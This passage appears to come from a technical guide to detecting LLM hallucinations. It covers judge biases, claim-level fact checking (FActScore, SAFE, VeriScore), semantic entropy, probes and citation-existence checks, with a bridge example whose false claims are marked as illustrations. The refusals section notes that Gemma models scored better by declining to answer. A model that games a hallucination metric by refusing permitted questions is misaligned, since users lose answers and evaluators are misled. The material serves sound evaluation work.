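Without a source, a judge model has only its own knowledge to rely on, the same knowledge that can mislead it when it judges faithfulness to a source. In the bridge answer, a well-informed judge could recognise that "eighteen years" and the Eiffel claim are false and that the Dawes Point claim is true. But it has no reliable way to tell whether an obscure journal article exists.

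### Position and self-preference

Judges that compare two answers can favour one because of where it appears in the prompt. A faithfulness judge normally assesses one answer, so order matters only if the prompt lists several claims or passages. HalluScan shuffles the claims for this reason. Checking one claim per call removes any effect of claim order but takes more calls. To test whether order matters with fewer calls, a team can run the labelled sample twice, with the claims in a different order the second time, and count how many verdicts change. If very few do, the team can keep listing several claims in one prompt.

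Judges may also favor their own writing or that of related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence for both effects and warns that a simple comparison can confuse bias with quality, because a model's own answers may be better. The cause of the lenient GPT-5.1 scores mentioned above is hard to identify. The paper attributes them to self-preference, but a judge that accepts true claims missing from the source would also give scores that are too high.

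Data from Valjakka and colleagues allow a rough check of whether two small judges favour their own answers when prompted to assess factual correctness. Gemma-2-9B missed 33% of the hallucinations in its own answers, 28% in Llama's and 40% in Mistral's. Llama-3-8B missed 63% in its own, 51% in Gemma's and 76% in Mistral's. Neither judge had its highest miss rate on its own answers. This is weak evidence, since some models' errors may be harder to spot, but it suggests that self-preference is a smaller problem for these judges than poor recall.

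Using a judge from another model family is still a sensible precaution, and so is leaving the writer's name out of the prompt, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labels naming the author can bias a judge in either direction. Neither precaution guarantees a neutral judge, so evaluators still need to check whether its recall and false-positive rate on human-labelled answers stay similar when a different model wrote the answers.

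### Unstable verdicts

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer because of random variation between runs or a change to the prompt or model. Random variation seems to be small on easy tasks. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* found no sign of it when judges regraded the same answers. Changing the prompt can matter far more, as it did when Valjakka and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge factual correctness instead of faithfulness. They also varied the prompt's structure and length separately, using GPT-5-mini, and found that the change of criterion made the difference.

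Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce random variation, but it can't correct a consistent bias. Lee and colleagues added majority voting to GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning. With random replacements, voting changed the loss of accuracy by less than five points on all four sets of questions, and increased it on three. A better safeguard is to fix the exact prompt and model version, and to rerun the judge on the labelled sample whenever either changes.

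A confidence score also helps separate borderline verdicts from clear ones. Developers used to calculate it from the probabilities that a model assigned to each possible verdict, but many providers no longer reveal these. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead prompted judges to give a confidence score from 0 to 100. The prompt included a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past, and an instruction to argue for "true" and then for "false" before deciding. On a collection of faithfulness tests, this prompt cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error (the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) from 8.9% to 3.8%. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost little accuracy with this prompt, but older ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost more.

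### Refusals

A strict judge may flag an answer such as "The source does not name the designer" because no passage states that the name is missing, even though a careful system should give that answer. The remedy is a fourth label, "no claim", for text that asserts nothing about the subject. Chen and colleagues similarly told their judge to accept supplementary remarks that make no specific factual claim.

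The exemption can also let errors through. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's labels matched human annotators' labels on 99% of a sample of answers. The one mismatch was a wrong answer containing the words "I don't know", which the judge classified as a refusal. Checking claims separately should prevent this, because the exemption then covers only the sentence that declines to answer.

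A refusal can also be wrong. If the system replied that the source does not say when the bridge opened, it would have failed the user without inventing anything. Teams should count refusals separately and check whether the source contained the answer, because otherwise a model can improve its hallucination score by answering less. Kulkarni and colleagues saw this with Gemma models, which often declined to answer and got better scores from GPT-4 as a result. Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, which Tamber and colleagues describe, tracks refusals by counting responses of five words or fewer, but polite refusals are usually longer than that.

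None of these results show how many false alarms the fourth label prevents. A team can measure this by including some correct refusals in its labelled sample and running the judge with and without the label.

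## Checking claims the source does not cover against outside evidence

A check against the source can show only that the source doesn't mention Dawes Point, Eiffel or the journal article. That is enough if the team's policy is to reject everything the source doesn't support, but not if the policy allows additions that are true.

Under the strict policy, four of the five claims in the bridge answer are errors, and the team needs no outside evidence. Under the permissive policy, the Dawes Point claim is acceptable and three errors remain, but the system has to check which additions are true. It needs to search for evidence only on the claims that the source check labelled "not mentioned", here three of the five.

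Under the permissive policy, a team also needs a rule for claims that contradict the source but agree with outside evidence, such as a building time of "nine years". A system that answers from a contract should probably follow the source, while a travel assistant could give both figures. The team may also want to reject true statements that don't answer the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found such statements in about two fifths of the long answers from a small model and from most of its retrained versions.

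### From an answer to a verdict

Most systems that check claims against outside evidence follow the same steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. "It took eighteen years to build and joins Dawes Point and Milsons Point" becomes two.
2. Make each claim readable alone, by replacing "it" with "the Sydney Harbour Bridge".
3. Drop whatever nobody could check, such as opinions and advice.
4. Search the web, an encyclopedia or another collection for evidence on each claim.
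5. Judge each claim against what the search found, using an entailment model or a language model.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score, or flag the claims that failed.

Language models are good at splitting an answer into claims. In a hand check of 410 claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense without it.

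Matching evidence to claims is harder. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims and had people mark the passages that settled each claim. Splitting improved the verdicts on rumours when the model got each claim with its own passages. When the model got the rumour's full evidence repeated after every claim, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse.

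### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known version of this method. For an answer y with a set of claims A, and a knowledge source C:

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over each claim a in A

The bracket is 1 if C supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The bridge answer scores 0.2 if C is the original one-sentence source, and 0.4 if C is a full history of the bridge that also confirms the Dawes Point claim.

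The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether C supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that C doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies checked against Wikipedia because this setup roughly meets these conditions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same three assumptions.

Two systems from 2024 extended the method to other subjects. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) used GPT-3.5 with Google Search, according to Bang and colleagues. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also used Google but changed which claims the system checks.

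| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Titles and extracts from up to ten Google results |
| Claims checked | Everything in the answer | Everything, after rewriting vague references and removing irrelevant claims | Only events and states that outside evidence could confirm |
| Claims without evidence | Not supported | Not supported | Unsupported, together with contradicted claims |

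SAFE and VeriScore also reward detail. If an answer has S supported claims and the target number of claims is K, recall is the smaller of S/K and 1. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall. This score is useful for ranking models, but it penalizes short answers even when every claim is supported, so a team looking for errors should use the verdicts on individual claims.

To validate FActScore, Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected a machine-generated list of the claims in each biography, and others checked each claim against Wikipedia. The annotation cost about $4 per biography. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

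The best automatic version for each system came within two percentage points of these scores. But a close average is little evidence that individual verdicts were correct, because false alarms and missed errors cancel out. Labelling claims at random would have missed InstructGPT's score by only 7.5 points. With retrieval, ChatGPT judged single claims better than the smaller model that Min and colleagues tested, but it accepted too many unsupported claims, so it overestimated two of the three scores by 5 to 7 points.

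SAFE was originally tested only on FActScore's biographies, according to Song and colleagues. They asked three raters to choose the list of claims with the most checkable content and the least of anything else, and the raters preferred VeriScore's list to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE because it left out the step that removes irrelevant claims, to save time and money. Still, some of SAFE's claims were useless, such as "3.2 is a number".

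### Newer systems

Work in 2025 focused on speed and better evidence. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trained one model to extract and verify claims together, instead of making separate calls for each claim. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) describes two other systems. VeriFact refines the claims and also checks for missing facts, while FaStFact speeds up the process and gathers stronger evidence. Another system, FIRE, keeps searching until it can reach a verdict on a claim.

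*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to control the whole process. The model groups claims about the same subject, searches only if its confidence in at least one of them is low, and writes a short note on what it found to use when checking the others. The three additions to the bridge answer might therefore need only one search. The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human labels. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

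| System | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0% |
| EAVer, with Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2% |

EAVer needed far fewer searches but accepted over a third of the unsupported claims. Its rate isn't strictly comparable with those of FActScore and FIRE, because Zheng and colleagues scored verdicts only on claims that matched the human list, and those two systems produced far fewer matches.

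Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a higher macro-F1 from memory than any of the older systems did with a search engine. On a second test set, it accepted 69% of the claims labeled unsupported. Those labels come from VeriScore, so some of the claims may have been true even though VeriScore found no evidence for them.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead splits less of the text. It judges simple sentences whole and breaks complicated ones into links between pairs of things. If the evidence doesn't settle a link, ElementCheck rewrites that part as a fuller claim and searches again.

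In a test with GPT-4o-mini, adding this second round raised the recall of unsupported sentences from 16% to 52%, while the share of supported sentences that the judge accepted fell from 95% to 89%. Giving the judge 20 search results instead of ten, without a second round, lowered recall to 11%, and using passages from the full pages lowered it to 9%. The judge probably mistook some of the extra text for support. A team that wants to catch more errors should therefore try a more specific second search before expanding the results of the first.

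### How splitting changes the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. The FActScore of the sentence depends entirely on how someone splits it:

| Claims | Supported | Score |
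|---|---|---|
| He was a mathematician; he was a philosopher; he was a food critic; he was French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| He was a French mathematician; he was a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |

If the system extracted only "he was a mathematician", the score would be 100%. Wanner and colleagues used several methods to split the same biographies into claims, and the average number of claims that accurately reflected the text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography.

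Splitting text into small claims is useful because it shows exactly where an error lies. Larger claims can also hide errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that systems often accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

Splitting can go too far, though. SAFE turned one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", so a single fact counted four times. Some claims also lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues cite a claim that a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. Evidence that he won the title and had the reputation doesn't show that the title strengthened it.

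Even a fixed method can extract different claims from the same answer. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, fewer than half of the answers produced identical lists. A team comparing two judges should therefore save one list of claims and give it to both.

### Refuted claims and claims without evidence

A search on the Eiffel claim finds a National Museum of Australia page that refutes it, while a search for the journal article finds nothing. FActScore and VeriScore give both claims the same label, although the claims need different responses.

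Missing evidence is far more common than refutation. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims (55%) and contradicted only 9 (2.8%). They left at least one part of another 128 claims (40%) unsettled, and they conflicted on the remaining 7. VeriScore would call all 144 claims in the last three groups unsupported, although the search results contradicted only one in sixteen of them. In a later example, Song and colleagues searched extensively for evidence on the claim that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, and found nothing for or against it.

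A rejection by VeriScore is weak evidence of an error. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an audit in which two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Among the claims on which the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A system that deleted every rejected claim would delete many that the evidence supports.

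Missing evidence means more when you would expect the page to contain it. PerplexityAI listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, but her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. That is a good reason to doubt the claim. The journal article's absence from a short history of the bridge isn't a good reason for doubt, because you wouldn't expect a short history to mention it.

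A checker should return "supported", "refuted" or "no evidence found". If it finds no evidence, it should search again with different words, consult a specialist source, or send the claim to a person for review. If the claim names an article, a software package or something else that a register would list, the next step is to check whether it appears there. Some recent work makes similar distinctions. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels unverifiable claims separately from non-factual ones, and *FactCorrector* (2026) counts how many claims have any evidence for or against them.

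The three-way choice is difficult for models. Song and colleagues got worse results with three labels than with two. In the ElementCheck study, VeriScore with GPT-4o-mini had a balanced accuracy of 74% with two labels and 52% with three, and ElementCheck itself reached 74% and 57%. Guessing would give 50% and 33%. The extra label is still worthwhile if a wrong verdict would do more harm than an undecided one. Akhter and colleagues found that when a model was unsure about part of a rumour, abstaining on that part caused fewer errors in the final verdict than a confident mistake did.

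### When the evidence misleads

The most common problem is that the knowledge source has no page on the subject. On FHSumBench, the set of summaries with planted additions, FActScore found knowledge for only 55.2% of the entities. The problem is worst for obscure subjects, where models also make the most mistakes. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known.

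The fact may also be on a different page from the one checked. Wikipedia's page on *Românul* mentions that Zamfir Arbore worked for it, but his own page does not, and one of Min and colleagues' annotators wrongly marked the claim as unsupported. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's own Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The measured precision of most models fell by about 20 percentage points.

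*FactAlign* (2024) reported that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference to SAFE. The counts from the two sources had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The two results are compatible because FactAlign could retrieve from more than one article, and because two sets of counts can rise and fall together even if one is always lower. So a team can't assume that a threshold chosen with one evidence source will work with another.

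Pages can also be wrong or contradict each other. A Wikipedia table correctly listed one directing award for the 2014 film *Kick*, but the page's text listed several and cited a news article that didn't support this. PerplexityAI repeated the error, and a checker that found only the text would have approved it. For important claims, a checker should look for a second page that doesn't rely on the first, and report any conflict instead of choosing one version.

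Old pages cause errors when the checker verifies facts that change. A page from 2022 would wrongly confirm that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. Storing the date of each answer and each page lets the checker prefer recent evidence for claims about the present.

When two people share a name, evidence about one can wrongly seem to support or contradict a claim about the other. Ralph Freeman, the consulting engineer on the bridge, had a son of the same name who was also a civil engineer, so a search on the name alone could return the wrong man's career. Adding a date or a project to the claim in step 2 reduces this risk.

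A page that repeats the model's own error is the hardest case to notice. If a travel site published the bridge answer, a checker could later find the site and count it as support for Eiffel. When a system answers from the web, the checker may also retrieve the same page that misled the system. Several pages with nearly the same wording should count as one source, and a page published after the answer should count for little unless it cites something older.

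### How common these methods are

Fewer studies check claims against outside evidence than the method's usefulness might suggest. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, 2026) examined 50 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 and excluded methods that need a supplied source. Of these, 37 dealt with factuality, and 34 used methods that need only a model's output, not its internal workings.

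Eleven of the 50 studies used outside evidence, mostly from Wikipedia, its companion database Wikidata or web search. The other 39 relied on information already stored in the models, or on signs of uncertainty in the models' answers and internal workings. The most common technique was an LLM judge, used in 17 studies, but only six of those gave the judge outside evidence. The reviewers note that retrieval adds cost and engineering work, and that rare, recent and copyright-restricted knowledge remains hard to check.

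## Comparing repeated answers when there is no evidence to check against

Many questions come without a source, and searching for evidence may be too slow or find nothing. A detector can still ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If the model is asked five times who designed the Sydney Harbour Bridge and answers Gustave Eiffel three times, Dorman Long once and Ralph Freeman once, the disagreement is a sign that it may be hallucinating, although it doesn't show which answer is right.

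### Why invented details vary

A model gives every possible next token a probability and usually draws one at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the training data stated a fact often, most of the probability tends to fall on that fact, and the answers agree. If the model has learned only that the answer should be, say, a famous engineer's name, the probability spreads over many plausible names, and each run may draw a different one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls wrong answers that depend on the random draw "confabulations".

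Comparing repeated answers doesn't catch a mistake that a model makes every time. A model that learned a common misconception will repeat it. Misreadings of a source also often recur, because the source is the same in each run. If a model takes a construction time from the wrong row of a table, five runs could all give "eighteen years".

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested several detectors that use no outside evidence and found that their scores more closely tracked whether an answer stayed the same across different prompts than whether it was correct.

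### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced the best-known repeated-sampling check in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023). The model writes N more answers to the same prompt, and the check scores each sentence of the first answer by how poorly it fits the others. Three variants apply the methods from earlier sections, with the extra answers in place of a source:

- The NLI variant uses each sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, and averages the contradiction scores.
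- The QA variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers them from the original answer and from each sample, and measures how often the choices differ.
- The prompted variant asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average.

For a sentence r, with contradiction probability C and entailment probability E against sample n, the NLI score is:

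score(r) = (1/N) × Σₙ C(r, n) ÷ (C(r, n) + E(r, n))

The formula leaves out the neutral probability, so a sample that doesn't mention the subject can add noise. The illustrative probabilities given earlier for the bridge answer were for a text that mentioned neither Dawes Point nor Eiffel. With those probabilities, the Dawes Point claim would score 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.40 and the Eiffel claim 0.07 ÷ 0.09 = 0.78. The prompted variant can make a true but optional detail look invented, because samples that leave out Dawes Point, for example, don't support the claim about it.

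Manakul and colleagues compared the variants on passages GPT-3 wrote about 238 people from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. Human annotators labeled the 1,908 sentences for accuracy. Every variant used the same 20 additional passages that GPT-3 wrote about each person. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding inaccurate sentences, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing scores 73.0% because that share of the sentences was inaccurate.

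| Variant | Score | Share of the possible improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| QA | 84.3% | 42% |
| NLI | 92.5% | 72% |
| Prompted | 93.4% | 76% |

All the variants used the same samples, so the differences come from how each one compared them. The NLI variant scored within a point of the prompted one and needs a much smaller model, so it is a sensible default. But the test used one old model and one kind of text, and nearly three quarters of the sentences were wrong. As noted earlier, SelfCheckGPT did much worse on RAGTruth.

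When Manakul and colleagues replaced the sampled answers with a reference text, the NLI and prompted variants mostly improved. A team that has evidence should therefore check answers against it directly.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Ask the model the question several times.
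2. Compare each answer with the first answer in every existing cluster. If each entails the other, given the question, add the answer to that cluster. Otherwise, start a new one.
3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each cluster c.
4. Calculate the entropy: SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c), summed over the clusters.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a precise answer entails a vaguer one. "It opened on 19 March 1932" entails "it opened in March 1932", but the second doesn't entail the first.

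The full version estimates P(c) from token probabilities. The discrete version needs only text and uses the share of answers in each cluster. For the five answers about the bridge's designer, it gives:

| Meaning | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) × ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gustave Eiffel | 3 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| Dorman Long | 1 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Ralph Freeman | 1 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 5 | 1.0 | 0.950 |

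The entropy would be 0 if all five answers agreed and ln 5 = 1.61 if they all differed. It would still be 0.950 if three answers had named Dorman Long and only one Eiffel. The score therefore applies to the question, not to any particular answer, and a high score can lead a system to withhold a correct answer.

Clustering can also exaggerate disagreement by separating compatible answers. Dorman Long and Ralph Freeman are compatible because Freeman was the firm's consulting engineer. Merging them would lower the entropy to 0.67. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others. The clustering treated these as different answers, so the model appeared uncertain.

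Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions because models given the passages made too few errors to study. The result therefore applies to errors caused by gaps in a model's knowledge, and doesn't show how well semantic entropy detects answers that are unfaithful to a source.

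Long answers rarely match as a whole, so Farquhar and colleagues split them into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the entropy over those answers and the claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method ranked errors better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

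### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes in every run. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of Llama-3-8B's hallucinations on one set of questions were identical across ten runs.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) separated errors that kept the same meaning in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores are almost inevitable, because an error that never varies has an entropy of zero and can't rank above a correct answer. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If that continues, semantic entropy will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

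The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to make it more confident in its mistakes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models before and after this training on about 22,000 factual questions. The number of wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 rose from at most 104 per model to between 560 and 2,061. When they sampled ten more answers to each of these questions, 68.4% of the confident errors came back unchanged.

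They also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 before the training to 0.51 after it. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues got from models that had already been trained this way. One possible explanation is that the lower figure covers only confident answers, since their paper describes repeated sampling only for confident errors. Confident errors made up between 5% and 16% of the trained models' errors, so the method could still work on many of the rest.

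A second model can expose some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error.

In long answers, one fabrication can make the next more consistent across repeated answers, because the model continues from what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for later fabrications in a run than for the first. A model that has already credited Eiffel might cite the same invented article each time it continues. Asking about each claim in a new conversation should give such errors more chance to vary.

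### Results with and without a source

Hajji and colleagues measured extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations separately, using six models and ten samples per question. Semantic entropy worked best on extrinsic hallucinations, but it and the other sampling-based methods did poorly on intrinsic ones. On questions about passages that contradict themselves, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 for Qwen-2.5-7B, slightly worse than guessing.

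The best method on those passages reached 0.722 from a single answer. It combines each token's probability with the model's attention to the input, which is the weight the input has in calculating that token. The researchers chose one of its settings using the same benchmarks they report, so its lead is probably somewhat exaggerated.

The paper's intrinsic category also includes unsupported additions. Since only the intrinsic tests supplied a passage, the result is best understood as a comparison between questions without a source and questions with one. It supports using repeated sampling for open questions, but not as the main check on a system that answers from documents.

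### Access and results by task

The choice of method also depends on what the model's provider reveals.

| Access needed | Methods | Where a team can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | SelfCheckGPT, discrete semantic entropy, stated confidence | Any model |
| Token probabilities | Perplexity, full semantic entropy | Models whose provider returns probabilities |
| Internal activations | Probes, attention-based methods | Models that the team runs itself |

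Perplexity is high when a model gave low probabilities to the words it wrote. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls the three levels of model access black-box, gray-box and white-box. The labels can mislead, because some other researchers use "white-box" for methods that need only token probabilities.

Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from four models and labels from GPT-4o-mini. The sampling methods used five answers per question. The table lists AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B first, then Qwen3-14B. SAPLMA is a probe trained on labelled answers.

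| Detector | Question answering | RAG | Summaries | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI variant | 0.74 / 0.63 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.60 / – |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.88 |

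More access to the model raised the best scores but didn't guarantee good ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, each of the three groups of methods had an average AUROC of about 0.66, and the methods that use activations ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. SAPLMA's scores may overstate how well it would do on new datasets, because Li and colleagues trained and tested detectors on separate parts of the same datasets.

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. The smaller number of samples may be one reason. Another is that two sound summaries often mention different details, so neither entails the other and each forms its own cluster. Perplexity scored higher than semantic entropy in every available comparison in the table and needs only one answer, so a team that can get token probabilities should try it first.

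### Why uncertainty scores can beat judges

*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) found that uncertainty scores generally beat LLM judges on question answering. The study had GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answer 1,000 questions from each of six collections, then answer each question 15 more times for comparison. On Gemini's answers to SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.88, while the best judge had 0.51.

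The scores also helped filter out wrong answers. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, 28% of Gemini's answers were correct. Among the answers that scored above 0.6 for confidence on the best text-only method, 63% were correct. *UQLM* (2025) describes uqlm, a Python package that provides these methods. The package can also average several scores using weights fitted to labelled answers, but on most of the collections this was little or no better than the best single score.

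These findings are compatible with the good results for judges that have a source, because the judges here saw only a question and a proposed answer and had to know or work out the right answer themselves. A judge with the bridge source only has to notice that "eighteen years" conflicts with "about eight years". The prompt also required an immediate verdict, which is a particular handicap on arithmetic. Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer models or other prompts might do better, and that they didn't test summarisation.

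In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) show how much requiring an immediate verdict can matter. They had models write true sentences, change one detail in each to make it false, and then judge both versions without a source.

| Model | Recall, immediate verdict | Recall, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% |
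| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% |

Precision stayed between 83% and 90% throughout. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught over 80% of the errors about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also caught a larger share of the errors about subjects with more Wikipedia page views, presumably because it had learned more about those subjects.

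Real hallucinations are probably harder to catch than these planted errors. A model that names the wrong country by mistake may not have learned the right answer, while one that changes "Scotland" to "Ireland" on request may well have. When Kadotani and colleagues hid the changed detail and had a model fill the gap, it produced the same false detail 3.17% of the time. This is above the chance rate of 0.775%, but is weak evidence that the planted errors resemble natural ones.

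### Probes for teams that run their own model

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers usually train probes on answers labelled correct or incorrect. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains them to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer. Once trained, the probe doesn't need repeated sampling, but it will probably miss the errors that semantic entropy misses because the model repeats them across answers.

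Probes trained on correctness can do better on repeated errors. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, the probes' AUROC on these errors was 0.75 to 0.86 when the training questions came from the same set as the test questions, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from another. A team would therefore need labelled answers from its own system to train a probe, and should retest it if the kind of question changes.

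The probe can use a different model from the one that wrote the answer. On one set of repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Qwen's own activations scored 0.825, while a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, which had only read Qwen's answers, scored 0.874. A team that uses a closed model might therefore be able to have an open model read the answers and train a probe on the open model's activations, although Tan and colleagues tested only answers from open models.

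## Looking up references, names and tool calls that may not exist

An existence lookup checks whether an item exists by searching a publication index, a software package register or an agent's action log, depending on the type of item. The journal article in the bridge answer needs this lookup because neither repeated sampling nor a comparison with the source can show whether it exists.

A failed search is stronger evidence that something doesn't exist when the index, register or log is more complete. If a log records every email an agent sends, an email missing from it was almost certainly never sent. But no index contains every publication, so an article missing from one may still be real.

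### Checking a reference step by step

In January 2026, a study reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led nowhere. Its author checked the same papers again with a stricter procedure and cut the figure to 0.14%. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes the new procedure, which the first five steps below roughly follow. İlter checked only whether each work exists, so a team also needs the sixth step:

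1. **Parse the reference** into title, authors, year, venue and any identifier. Use the original file if possible, because text extracted from a PDF often loses spaces and breaks identifiers.
2. **Search by identifier**, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), and compare the registered title with the cited one. A working identifier may belong to a different paper.
3. **Search by title** in large indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex if the identifier doesn't settle the matter.
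4. **Match approximately.** İlter scores how similar two titles are, character by character. A score of at least 85% is a match and 50% to 85% is a partial match. Every important word must also have a close counterpart, so that changing one key term doesn't go unnoticed.
5. **Separate garbled references from invented ones** by comparing authors and venues, and have a person check whatever remains unclear.
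6. **Check that the work supports the claim**, with an entailment model or a judge.

The result should distinguish "not found" from "not checked". A reference is "not checked" if the search failed or the reference contained too little information to search for. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of orthodontic advice from five models, counting failed searches as missing references raised the measured hallucination rate from 74.2% to 89.8%.

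The bridge answer gives no title, author or identifier for the article, so the only useful search is for the journal. If a register of journals doesn't list the *Journal of Harbour Engineering*, the article is almost certainly invented too.

### Garbled references and invented ones

Step 5 is the hardest because many invented references contain real parts. İlter found 13 fabrications among the 9,012 references he could check, and nine of the 13 mixed details from real publications with false ones. One cited a long paper on "ContrastiveMix" by Lin, Chen and Liu at a 2024 conference. The real ContrastiveMix is a short paper from the same conference, by Do, Lee and Hwang, on a different subject. Two others had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so checking only that the identifier worked would not have caught them.

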